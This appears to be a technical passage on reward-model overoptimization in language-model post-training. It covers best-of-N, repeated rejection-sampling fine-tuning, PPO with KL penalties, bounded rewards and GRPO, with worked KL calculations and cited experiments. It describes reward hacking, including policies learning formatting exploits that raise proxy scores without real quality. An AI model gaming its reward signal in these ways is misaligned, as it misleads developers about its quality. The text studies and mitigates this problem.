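Keeping the top tenth of responses applies much more pressure than keeping the best of ten. If developers keep the top fraction p, each kept response becomes 1/p times as likely, and the probability of every other response falls to zero. The log of the density ratio is ln(1/p) for every kept response, so the KL is also ln(1/p). For the top tenth this is 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed scores.

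| Rule | Average samples per kept response | KL (nats) | Win rate against reference policy | Proxy gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.54 |
| Top tenth | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% | 1.75 |
| Best of 26 | 26 | 2.30 | 96.3% | 1.98 |

For the same number of samples, thresholding applies more optimization pressure than best-of-10, because best-of-10 returns a response even when none of its ten samples reaches the top tenth, which happens 35% of the time. At equal KL, best-of-n gets a higher reward because it gives more weight to the very best responses, while thresholding weights the whole top tenth equally. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n is better per nat of KL and thresholding is better per unit of computation.

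The number of draws needed to get a passing response also gives an estimate of the threshold's KL, without any model probabilities. If the policy draws until a response passes, and the first pass is on draw M, then the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL. A response that passes on the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats, and one that passes on the first gives zero.

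With a pass/fail reward, such as a check on a final answer, keeping only the passing responses also applies ln(1/p) nats of optimization pressure, where p is now the pass rate. That is 0.69 nats for a prompt the model passes half the time and 4.61 nats for one it passes 1% of the time. Once every response to a prompt passes, the pressure on that prompt stops. With a learned reward model it continues, because scores almost never tie and there is always a top tenth to select.

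Very hard prompts usually get no pressure either, because none of their sampled responses pass. At a pass rate of 1%, a batch of 16 samples contains a passing response only 15% of the time, and otherwise the prompt contributes no training data. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) describes a variant by Xiong and colleagues that also drops prompts whose responses all pass, leaving only the prompts where selection makes a difference.

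### How rounds compound

After k rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with n samples per prompt, the policy's responses have the same distribution of scores as best-of-(n^k) sampling from the reference policy, provided that the reward model stays fixed, no two responses tie, and the policy learns to imitate each round's winners perfectly. After one round, a response from the new policy falls below quantile u of the reference policy's scores with probability u^n, just as a best-of-n winner does. The second round draws n responses from this new policy, so its winner falls below u with probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After k rounds the probability is u^(n^k), the same as for best-of-(n^k).

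Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore use 12 samples per prompt but apply as much pressure as best-of-64. A single round of best-of-12 would reach only 1.57 nats. The values in the last column of the table are calculated, not measured, using the law for gold reward that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, with the peak placed at 2.5 nats as in the earlier example.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Samples per prompt | Equivalent n | KL from original (nats) | Share of peak gold gain |
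|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.84 | 98% |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.55 | 88% |
| 5 | 20 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 71% |
| 8 | 32 | 65,536 | 10.09 | −2% |

Eight rounds apply slightly more optimization pressure than the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested, using 32 samples per prompt instead of 60,000. Overshooting the best n is hard with ordinary best-of-N because doubling n takes twice as many samples. With repeated fine-tuning, one round too many takes only four more samples per prompt.

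The KL from the previous round's policy is a poor warning sign of accumulated optimization pressure. It is 0.64 nats in every round, and even the sum over three rounds, 1.91 nats, is well below the KL of 3.17 nats from the original model. Developers who want to know how much pressure they have applied need to keep the original model and measure the KL from it.

Selection by threshold also compounds over rounds. If developers recompute the threshold each round to keep the top quarter of responses, three rounds leave the top 1/64 of the original distribution, a KL divergence of 4.16 nats. With a fixed score threshold, once a round of fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of kept responses, every new response passes and the policy stops changing.

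Selection at inference time multiplies the pressure again. Serving the three-round policy with best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a family of methods for this combination, which train the policy to produce good best-of-N winners rather than good single samples.

### What breaks the identity

The n^k result assumes that the policy perfectly imitates the best-of-n distribution in every round, and any shortfall compounds across rounds. If each round of best-of-4 moves the policy only as far as best-of-2 would, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-8, a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, instead of best-of-64.

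Pooling responses across prompts distributes the optimization pressure unevenly. *Aletheia* (2026) describes the original RAFT as keeping the K highest-scoring prompt-response pairs in a whole batch. But a learned reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. Suppose two prompts have equally good responses, but the scores average 2 for one and 0 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting the top half of the pool keeps 84% of the first prompt's responses and 16% of the second's. This applies 0.17 nats of optimization pressure to the first prompt and 1.84 to the second, whereas selecting the top half for each prompt separately would apply 0.69 to each. The first prompt also supplies five times as much training data as the second.

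*Aletheia* measured a related problem with pass/fail rewards while training a 14-billion-parameter model to verify code. The model scored 51.2 when fine-tuned on every passing response and 67.2 when fine-tuned on at most five per prompt. Without the cap, most of the training examples came from easy prompts, and the model overfitted to them.

Resetting the weights to the original model each round removes the compounding only if developers also sample from the original model. Each round's target is then best-of-n, and choosing the best response from all the samples across k rounds gives best-of-(kn), which is best-of-12 in the running example. If developers reset the weights but train on winners sampled from the latest policy, the target after k rounds is still best-of-(n^k).

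Finally, a new reward model may rank the responses differently. If so, the second round selects for something else, and the exponents no longer multiply. A response can be selected in both rounds because of an error only if both reward models make that error.

### Imitating best-of-N more closely

Plain fine-tuning on the winners imitates best-of-N rather badly. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization. It used the same reward model for selection and evaluation, which separates the quality of the imitation from errors in the reward. Fine-tuning on best-of-8 winners improved only marginally on the reference policy.

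In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result in GPT-2 models tuned to write positive film reviews. Across 32 runs with n from 10 to 600, fine-tuning on the winners moved the policy too far from the reference for the reward it gained, and no run reached the frontier of the best results at each KL. The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because the imitation loss penalizes a policy for missing the winners but only indirectly for producing other unusual text. A policy can therefore move away from the reference without a matching gain in reward. How far it moves also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

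BoNBoN trains on the worst of the n samples as well as the best. Under the best-of-n policy, the log-probability of the best sample relative to the worst exceeds its reference value by (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) on average, which is 18.15 nats for n = 8. A contrastive loss trains the policy toward this gap. With this loss alone, the policy can widen the gap by lowering the probability of both samples, as long as the worst sample's probability falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Adding the imitation loss prevents this by keeping up the best sample's probability.

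With both losses, the policy reached win rates of around 85%, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. Methods that train directly on preference pairs had to change the policy much more to reach comparable win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL did not reflect these changes in length well, so two policies with similar KL could produce very different responses.

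Best-of-N distillation (BOND), introduced by Sessa and colleagues, trains a policy to imitate best-of-N by minimizing a divergence between the two, and the choice of divergence affects the result. Minimizing the *forward* KL, which averages over best-of-N's responses, is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. It penalizes the policy for missing any kind of response that best-of-N produces, which tends to spread the policy too widely. The *backward* KL averages over the policy's own responses and penalizes it for producing responses that best-of-N wouldn't, which can make the policy too narrow. The *Jeffreys* divergence is a weighted average of the two.

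Minimizing the backward KL is a form of reinforcement learning. For long responses, the log-probability under best-of-N is the log-probability under the reference policy plus (N−1) ln u, up to a constant, where u is the response's reward quantile under the reference policy. The policy closest to best-of-N therefore maximizes the average of ln u minus a KL penalty with weight 1/(N−1), which is 0.067 for best-of-16. Because the reward is a logarithm, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much reward as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so the policy gains most by avoiding bad responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more robust to flaws in the reward model, but they don't measure gold reward in their experiments.

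They compared the objectives on news summarization, using a reward model that scored whether the article supported the summary. For N of 4, 8 and 16, weighting the two divergences equally reduced both. Forward KL alone, which is plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning, did worse on reward quantiles. They also tested compounding by repeatedly distilling best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a recent copy of the policy, updated every 1,000 steps. Single-target runs levelled off, as expected once the policy matches its target, while the repeated runs kept improving. Both kinds of run had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL, which supports the n^k identity as an approximation for proxy reward.

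The variational method of Amini and colleagues optimizes only the backward KL, using PPO. In the film-review experiment, half of the points on the reward-KL frontier came from this method, 33% from PPO on the usual KL-penalized reward, and 7% from BoNBoN. Best-of-N itself still outperformed all the trained policies.

### What training adds to selection

Selection only chooses among responses the model already writes to a given prompt, but training on the winners changes parameters that all prompts share. If winning responses contain slightly more bulleted lists than losing ones, the policy may start to use lists on all prompts, including those where a list would never have won. The next round of samples would then contain more lists even before selection.

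This generalization also makes the method useful. In a summarization experiment, Amini and colleagues trained on posts from two internet forums about relationships and tested on posts from both those forums and others. A separate, larger reward model evaluated the summaries. The trained policies mostly did about equally well on both groups, so their learning carried over to new topics. The experiment used only N = 100, so it can't show where more pressure would start to reduce quality.

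Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of the harmful kind of generalization in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They removed formatting such as lists and headings from responses and scored the text again to measure how much of the growth in the proxy-gold gap came from formatting. In a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a related reward model, formatting's share rose from −20% at step 100, when it was making the gap smaller, to 35% at step 600. Best-of-N with up to 256 samples from the same starting model and the same reward model showed no contribution from formatting. The policy was trained with a policy gradient, which also learns from bad responses, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which only imitates the selected ones, might not learn to exploit formatting as quickly. Still, the result shows that a policy can learn to exploit a reward model in a way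 that best-of-N from its starting model does not reveal.

Some of the policy's movement away from the original model during training also adds no reward. Sessa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with J-BOND, a less compute-intensive version of BOND that repeatedly distills best-of-2 from a copy of the policy. In one run they replaced this copy every 50 steps, and in another they updated it gradually, as a moving average of the policy's weights. Proxy reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL from the original model grew much less with the moving average. The extra KL in the first run was therefore not needed for the reward, and KL alone would have overstated how strongly that run had optimized against the reward model.

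They then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, at four strengths of KL penalty. J-BOND's KL grew linearly, as the compounding formula predicts for a fixed n, and at the same KL its proxy reward was higher than in any of the REINFORCE runs. It also scored higher on tests that did not use the reward model, including 54.2% against 45.4% on school mathematics problems. These test scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so any later fall in quality would not appear in them.

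### Gold reward over repeated rounds

No published experiment seems to have measured gold reward over successive rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning against a fixed learned reward model, so the decline predicted in the table above is untested for this method. The available evidence covers either a single selection step or a different training algorithm.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) varied n in rejection sampling on film reviews and measured how often the policy's text beat human-written text. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate was 28.4% at n = 16, 32.0% at both 32 and 64, and 34.2% at 128. It never declined over this range, which corresponds to a KL of 1.84 to 3.86 nats, or two to about three and a half rounds of best-of-4. Further training the reward model to resist exploitation raised the win rate more than the eightfold increase in samples did, to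 38.2% at n = 16 and between 36% and 40% at larger n.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tracked gold reward over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using PPO rather than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, they collected new preference labels on the latest policy's responses, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. In the first round, gold reward turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. When they restarted each round from the original model and trained the reward model on all the labels so far, the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank each round, although the improvements were small after the third.

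Starting each round from the previous policy gave much worse results. The KL accumulated, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A comparison run that refreshed the reward model in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round. New labels therefore weren't enough to recover a policy that had already overoptimized. Starting from weights between the old and new ones gave steady improvement on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

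Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's loss of variety, and the same mechanism should affect rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After one perfect round of best-of-4, about 6% of responses still come from the half that the reward model ranked lower. After two rounds, only about 1 in 65,000 do. If a better reward model later scores some of those responses highly, selection has little chance to bring them back, because the policy almost never produces them. Sampling some responses from the original model in every round would keep them available.

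The changes differ greatly in size, however. Wolf and colleagues used an extremely weak KL penalty (a weight of 0.0001). Best-of-4 would need about 145 perfect rounds to reach 200 nats. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about where to start each round than about how many rounds are safe.

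## Proximal policy optimization (PPO)

In PPO, the optimization pressure depends on how long the run lasts, how large its steps are and how strong its KL penalty is. Developers can't set the pressure in advance, as they can by choosing n in best-of-N or n and the number of rounds in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so they have to measure it as training proceeds.

### One update

The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. The training code then assigns a reward to every token. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each token receives a penalty of β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. The reward model's score is added to the last token's reward. With β = 0.05, a token that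 is 1.5 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy receives a penalty of 0.02. If the log ratio for the whole response is 4 nats, the penalties add up to 0.2, and a score of 1.3 becomes a total reward of 1.1.

A second network, the value network or *critic*, predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the response will receive. The token's *advantage* is the outcome minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, and the response finally receives 1.1. Ignoring the small KL penalties, the advantage is 0.3 if the outcome is measured by the critic's next prediction and 0.7 if it is measured by the final reward. Using the next prediction carries over the critic's errors, while using the final reward adds noise because it credits the token with everything that happened later. PPO usually blends the two with a parameter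 λ, where 0 uses only the next prediction and 1 uses only the final reward. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. Let A be the advantage and ρ the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

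min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the batch was new. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once ρ falls below 0.8. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies and pulls it back. After one to four gradient steps, the training code discards the batch and the updated policy writes a new one.

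### Two limits on movement

Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so its limit resets with each batch. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could become 20% more likely with each batch and be almost certain after 38. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference policy, which stays fixed for the whole run, so only the penalty limits how far the policy moves in total.

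Clipping has no effect when there is only one gradient step per batch, because ρ equals 1 for every token on the first step. Lambert notes that developers often take only one. Tülu 3 uses four steps per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. With one step per batch, the learning rate and the KL penalty are the main remaining restraints.

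### The optimum of the penalized objective

Leaving aside clipping and the critic, PPO with a KL penalty tries to maximize the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL from the reference policy. The best possible policy for this objective is the exponential tilt, the same distribution that soft best-of-N approaches:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r(y), which gives β·ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

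objective = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy π. The KL in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. No policy at the same KL from the reference as π* has a higher expected reward, since it would then have a higher objective than π*. The tilts for different values of β therefore form the reward-KL frontier.

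A one-point lead in score multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The tilt therefore depends on the size of the score differences, while best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If an error in the reward model adds three points to a bad response's score, the odds in its favour rise about 400-fold at β = 0.5.

The effect on reward and KL is easy to calculate if the proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying their density by exp(r/β) moves the mean up by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared shift divided by 2σ², so

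gain = σ²/β, KL = σ²/(2β²), and therefore gain = σ·√(2·KL)

With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the tilt gains 2 standard deviations at 2 nats, which is exactly the upper bound that Aouad and colleagues proved.

| β (with σ = 1) | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 |

The last two rows are unrealistic because real scores don't follow a normal distribution that far out, but they show how little a small β restrains the policy. The formula also implies the pressure varies between prompts. A prompt whose scores have twice the spread gets four times the KL for the same β, whereas best-of-N applies the same KL to every prompt with long responses.

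### Why real runs miss the optimum

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes PPO as only one approximate optimizer of this objective and says it has to manage sampling, credit assignment and variance, among other things. The policy can't learn directly from a high-scoring response that it never samples. An inaccurate critic assigns credit to the wrong tokens. The policy can't adjust each response's probability separately because all responses share the same parameters.

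Many runs also end long before they could converge. If β = 0.01 puts the optimum thousands of nats from the reference policy, the final policy depends mainly on the length of the run and very little on β.

Aouad and colleagues avoided the training errors by approximating the tilt directly. They drew 8,192 responses to each prompt and weighted each by exp(r/β). However, the KL divergence of these weights from equal weights cannot exceed ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats. The method shows how an ideal optimizer would affect gold reward at moderate KL, but not how PPO does.

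*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a different approximate optimizer, which learns the value of each possible next token. On summarization and dialogue tasks, the two reached very similar proxy rewards at each KL across a range of penalty weights. The details of PPO may therefore matter little for the trade-off between proxy reward and KL. The comparison doesn't include the exact frontier, so both could fall short of it by a similar amount.

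### How pressure accumulates

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the policy's KL from the reference policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the KL, while doubling N in best-of-N adds only about 0.69 nats.

A simplified policy gradient produces the same growth. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·r), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t steps, the policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(η·t·r), which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/(η·t). With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, 200 steps give a gain of 2 standard deviations at a KL of 2 nats, and 400 steps give a gain of 4 at 8 nats. The KL grows with the square of the number of steps because each step starts from the last policy and pushes in the same direction.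 Steps in random directions would partly cancel, and the KL would grow only in proportion to their number.

The KL between successive policies badly understates the total movement, as it does with repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Summed over the 200 steps, it is only 0.01 nats. Training software often logs the KL from the policy that generated the batch, which helps to spot unstable updates but doesn't measure accumulated optimization pressure.

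KL also grows at different rates in different runs. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. They add that, in a well-tuned implementation, PPO restrains each update, so KL from the reference policy grows much more slowly than it otherwise would. Step counts are therefore comparable only between runs with the same setup.

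### The law for gold reward

For PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted a different law from the one for best-of-N. With d again standing for the square root of KL,

gold reward = d·(a − b·ln d)

The slope of this curve is a − b − b·ln d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold reward at that peak is b times the peak's d. It returns to the reference policy's level at 2.72 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times its KL. If KL grows with the square of the step count, d grows in proportion to steps, and the law can be restated in terms of training length:

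| Steps, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Share of peak gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | −30% |

Training for half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the possible gain, and training for twice the ideal number loses 39%. A developer who is unsure of the ideal number is therefore better off stopping early.

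Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy reward model, so only b changed. The position of the peak is very sensitive to b. If a = 0.52 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at 24.5 nats, and lowering b by 10% moves it to 44 nats. Small errors in the fit can therefore cause large errors in the predicted position of the peak.

The law is also wrong near zero, where its slope becomes infinite, because no policy can improve that fast. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gain can't exceed 1.41·d. With the illustrative coefficients, the law exceeds this limit only below about 0.0001 nats, so the flaw hardly affects predictions about the peak. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d requires a third coefficient,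 and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was still nearly logarithmic.

The flaw matters more when the law is applied to many short runs. Gao and colleagues used the law to estimate the benefit of splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, splitting the run raises the final gold reward by b·d·ln k. With the illustrative coefficients, four rounds would add 1.4 standard deviations to the 1.0 that a single run gains over the same distance. The predicted benefit grows without limit as k increases, because every round starts again on the steepest part of the curve. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail below some minimum distance. The assumption that a and b stay constant is also doubtful, because new reward models did not fix the overoptimized policies in experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

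The evidence for this law is weaker than for the best-of-N law. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. Later work has reproduced the general shape. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 15 passes through the data, and reward from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model again rose and then fell as KL increased.

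### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. At a given KL from the initial policy, gold reward was the same for every weight. A stronger penalty made the run level off at a lower KL, so it affected gold reward in the same way as stopping early. The penalty also raised proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

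In the simplified policy gradient, the KL penalty is exactly equivalent to early stopping. It shrinks each step by an amount proportional to how far the policy has already tilted, so the policy passes through the same tilts more slowly and stops at the tilt set by β. With β = 0.5, the policy reaches a KL of 0.8 nats after 200 steps, compared with 2 nats without the penalty, and then levels off at 2 nats. Real PPO must follow a different path, because the penalty changed the proxy reward at a given KL. The penalty may discourage changes that don't raise the proxy reward, so that more of the KL comes from changes that do. If the extra proxy reward comes from the proxy's errors, the gold reward doesn't increase.

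Lambert disagrees with this finding and writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but he doesn't report measurements. Settling the question requires comparing gold reward at equal KL, but most later PPO experiments compare runs of equal length.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) varied the KL penalty after flipping 25% of the preference labels. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which also greatly reduced performance. Fu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Early stopping could produce both results, so neither contradicts Gao and colleagues. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw no improvement from a KL penalty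 either, though they trained with GRPO.

Changing the reward seems to help more. When Coste and colleagues also combined several reward models conservatively, for example by using the lowest of their scores, a penalty weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of performance. A general reason, given in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that a policy under a KL penalty still maximizes the same flawed proxy, only within a smaller set of policies.

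The same paper points out that some recent large training runs have dropped the KL penalty, including PPO runs on reasoning problems. Those runs used rule-based rewards, such as checks on the final answer, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping the penalty risks overoptimization when the reward comes from a learned model. They instead penalize large gradients, which steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in parameters. This achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty, but they tested it with a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO.

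### PPO runs with and without a bounded reward

Fu and colleagues trained four models with PPO on a dataset of helpful dialogues. They measured quality by how often the language model GPT-5-nano chose the policy's response over one from the model before PPO. The table shows the runs with the ordinary, unbounded proxy reward.

| Base model | Policy learning rate | Win rate starts to fall | What followed |
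|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | after about 10,000 steps | gradual decline |
| Gemma2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | after about 1,500 steps | proxy reward collapsed at about 2,600 steps and the win rate fell to zero |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | after about 1,600 steps | proxy reward and win rate both collapsed between about 2,500 and 4,000 steps |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | not observed | slow improvement |

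Two failures occurred here. The policy is overoptimizing when the proxy reward rises but the win rate falls. When the proxy reward collapses too, PPO is failing to optimize its own objective, so too much optimization pressure can't be the whole explanation.

Qwen3-4B-Base remained stable, but its run may have been too short to show a decline. It covered only a tenth of the 43,000 training prompts, or about 4,300 steps. Gemma2-2B took more than twice as long to start declining, even at three times the learning rate. The comparison with Llama3.1-8B is fairer, because the two runs had the same length and learning rate. But each policy was trained with a reward model built from its own base model, so the difference in stability could come from the policy or from the reward model. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive.

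The learning rate probably explains part of the variation too. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with A2C, which has a critic but no clipping, and halved the learning rate for each model. Gemma2-2B began to overoptimize at about 15,000 steps, Gemma2-9B collapsed at about 3,400, and Llama3.1-8B didn't clearly fail. All three lasted longer, even without clipping, but because the algorithm also changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

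Fu and colleagues then bounded the reward using a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). They take a response's score, subtract the score of a response sampled from the reference policy, and put the difference through the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward is a probability between 0 and 1. Raising a response's lead over the reference from five points to ten adds less than 0.01 to the reward, compared with five points under the ordinary reward. For a given reference response, the formula doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses, so it would make no difference to best-of-N. It does affect PPO, which responds to the size of the reward, because extreme scores now add little reward.

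With PAR, Gemma2-2B improved steadily, Gemma2-9B remained stable, and Llama3.1-8B kept a win rate above 60%. PAR made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5-nano's judgments on 200 comparisons and agreed with about 75% of them. All 200 comparisons came from a PAR run, so this check doesn't measure how well GPT-5-nano judges the degraded text from the other runs.

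The researchers attribute the benefit mainly to steadier training of the critic. The critic learns by minimizing squared errors, so very large rewards make its training unstable. Its predictions then produce inaccurate advantages and overly large policy updates. The critic's loss was indeed steadier with PAR, and PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Their theorem adds little support because it only limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million. A simpler and stronger argument is that a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

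Bounding the reward does not always help. In another experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B for one pass over about 33,000 general prompts and compared the final policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. The length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% with the ordinary reward, 70.8% with PAR, and 0.0% when the reward was clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average. Clipping probably failed because the running average rises as the policy's scores improve, which also raises the ceiling.

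These final win rates overstate how much PAR helps a developer who can stop training at the right time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it has a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. The reward model's predicted preference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became unreliable above that. PAR's reward flattens in the same region, so the policy gains less from reaching scores that no longer indicate quality.

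## Group policy gradients (GRPO)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits the critic, which Fu and colleagues identified as the source of much of PPO's instability. Instead, it uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the expected score. DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 for its DeepSeekMath model and later used it to train the reasoning model R1. Rewards in this kind of training usually come from a rule, such as a check of the final answer, so much of the theory and evidence about GRPO concerns rule-based rewards rather than learned reward models.

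### The update

For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of G responses and the reward function scores them. A response's advantage is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so GRPO can't credit a good step in a bad answer. PPO can in principle do so with its critic. GRPO then updates the policy using PPO's clipped objective.

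GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. If two responses have the same advantage, each token in a 100-token response gets five times the weight of each token in a 500-token response. Lian (2025) argues in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that this favours short responses. That is true when advantages are positive, but when they are negative, the averaging penalizes each token of a long response less, so it can also favour long, bad answers over short, bad ones. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, weights all tokens in the group equally.

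The KL penalty also moves, from the reward to a separate term in the loss, usually with the k3 estimator. DAPO drops it altogether.

If every response in a group has the same score, all advantages are zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty. As with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this happens often with pass/fail rewards but almost never with a learned reward model, so GRPO keeps optimizing against a learned reward model on nearly every prompt until training ends.

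### Why G is not n

GRPO trains on every response in the group, not only the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the two worst responses affect the update as much as the two best.

A larger n makes best-of-N more selective, whereas a larger G mainly makes GRPO's estimates of the average score and the spread of scores more accurate. In a simplified calculation, scores are normally distributed and a small step changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its expected advantage. The gain in reward is then proportional to the average standard deviation within a group, which approaches the true standard deviation as G grows.

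| n or G | KL of best-of-n (nats) | GRPO's gain per step, relative to a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 90% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 99% |

Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 8 to 64 more than doubles the KL of best-of-n but makes a GRPO step only about 10% stronger. The number and size of the steps affect GRPO's optimization pressure far more than group size does. With large groups, this model behaves like the simplified policy gradient described for PPO, in which doubling the number of steps quadruples the KL.

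The size of a real step is also hard to predict. Kaddour (2026) points out in *Target Policy Optimization* that the scores determine which responses should gain probability, but the learning rate, clipping and other optimizer settings determine how much they gain. Kaddour proposes calculating a target distribution over the sampled responses and training the policy to match it, so that the gradient vanishes once the policy matches the target. Ordinary GRPO has no such stopping point within a batch.

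### Dividing by the standard deviation

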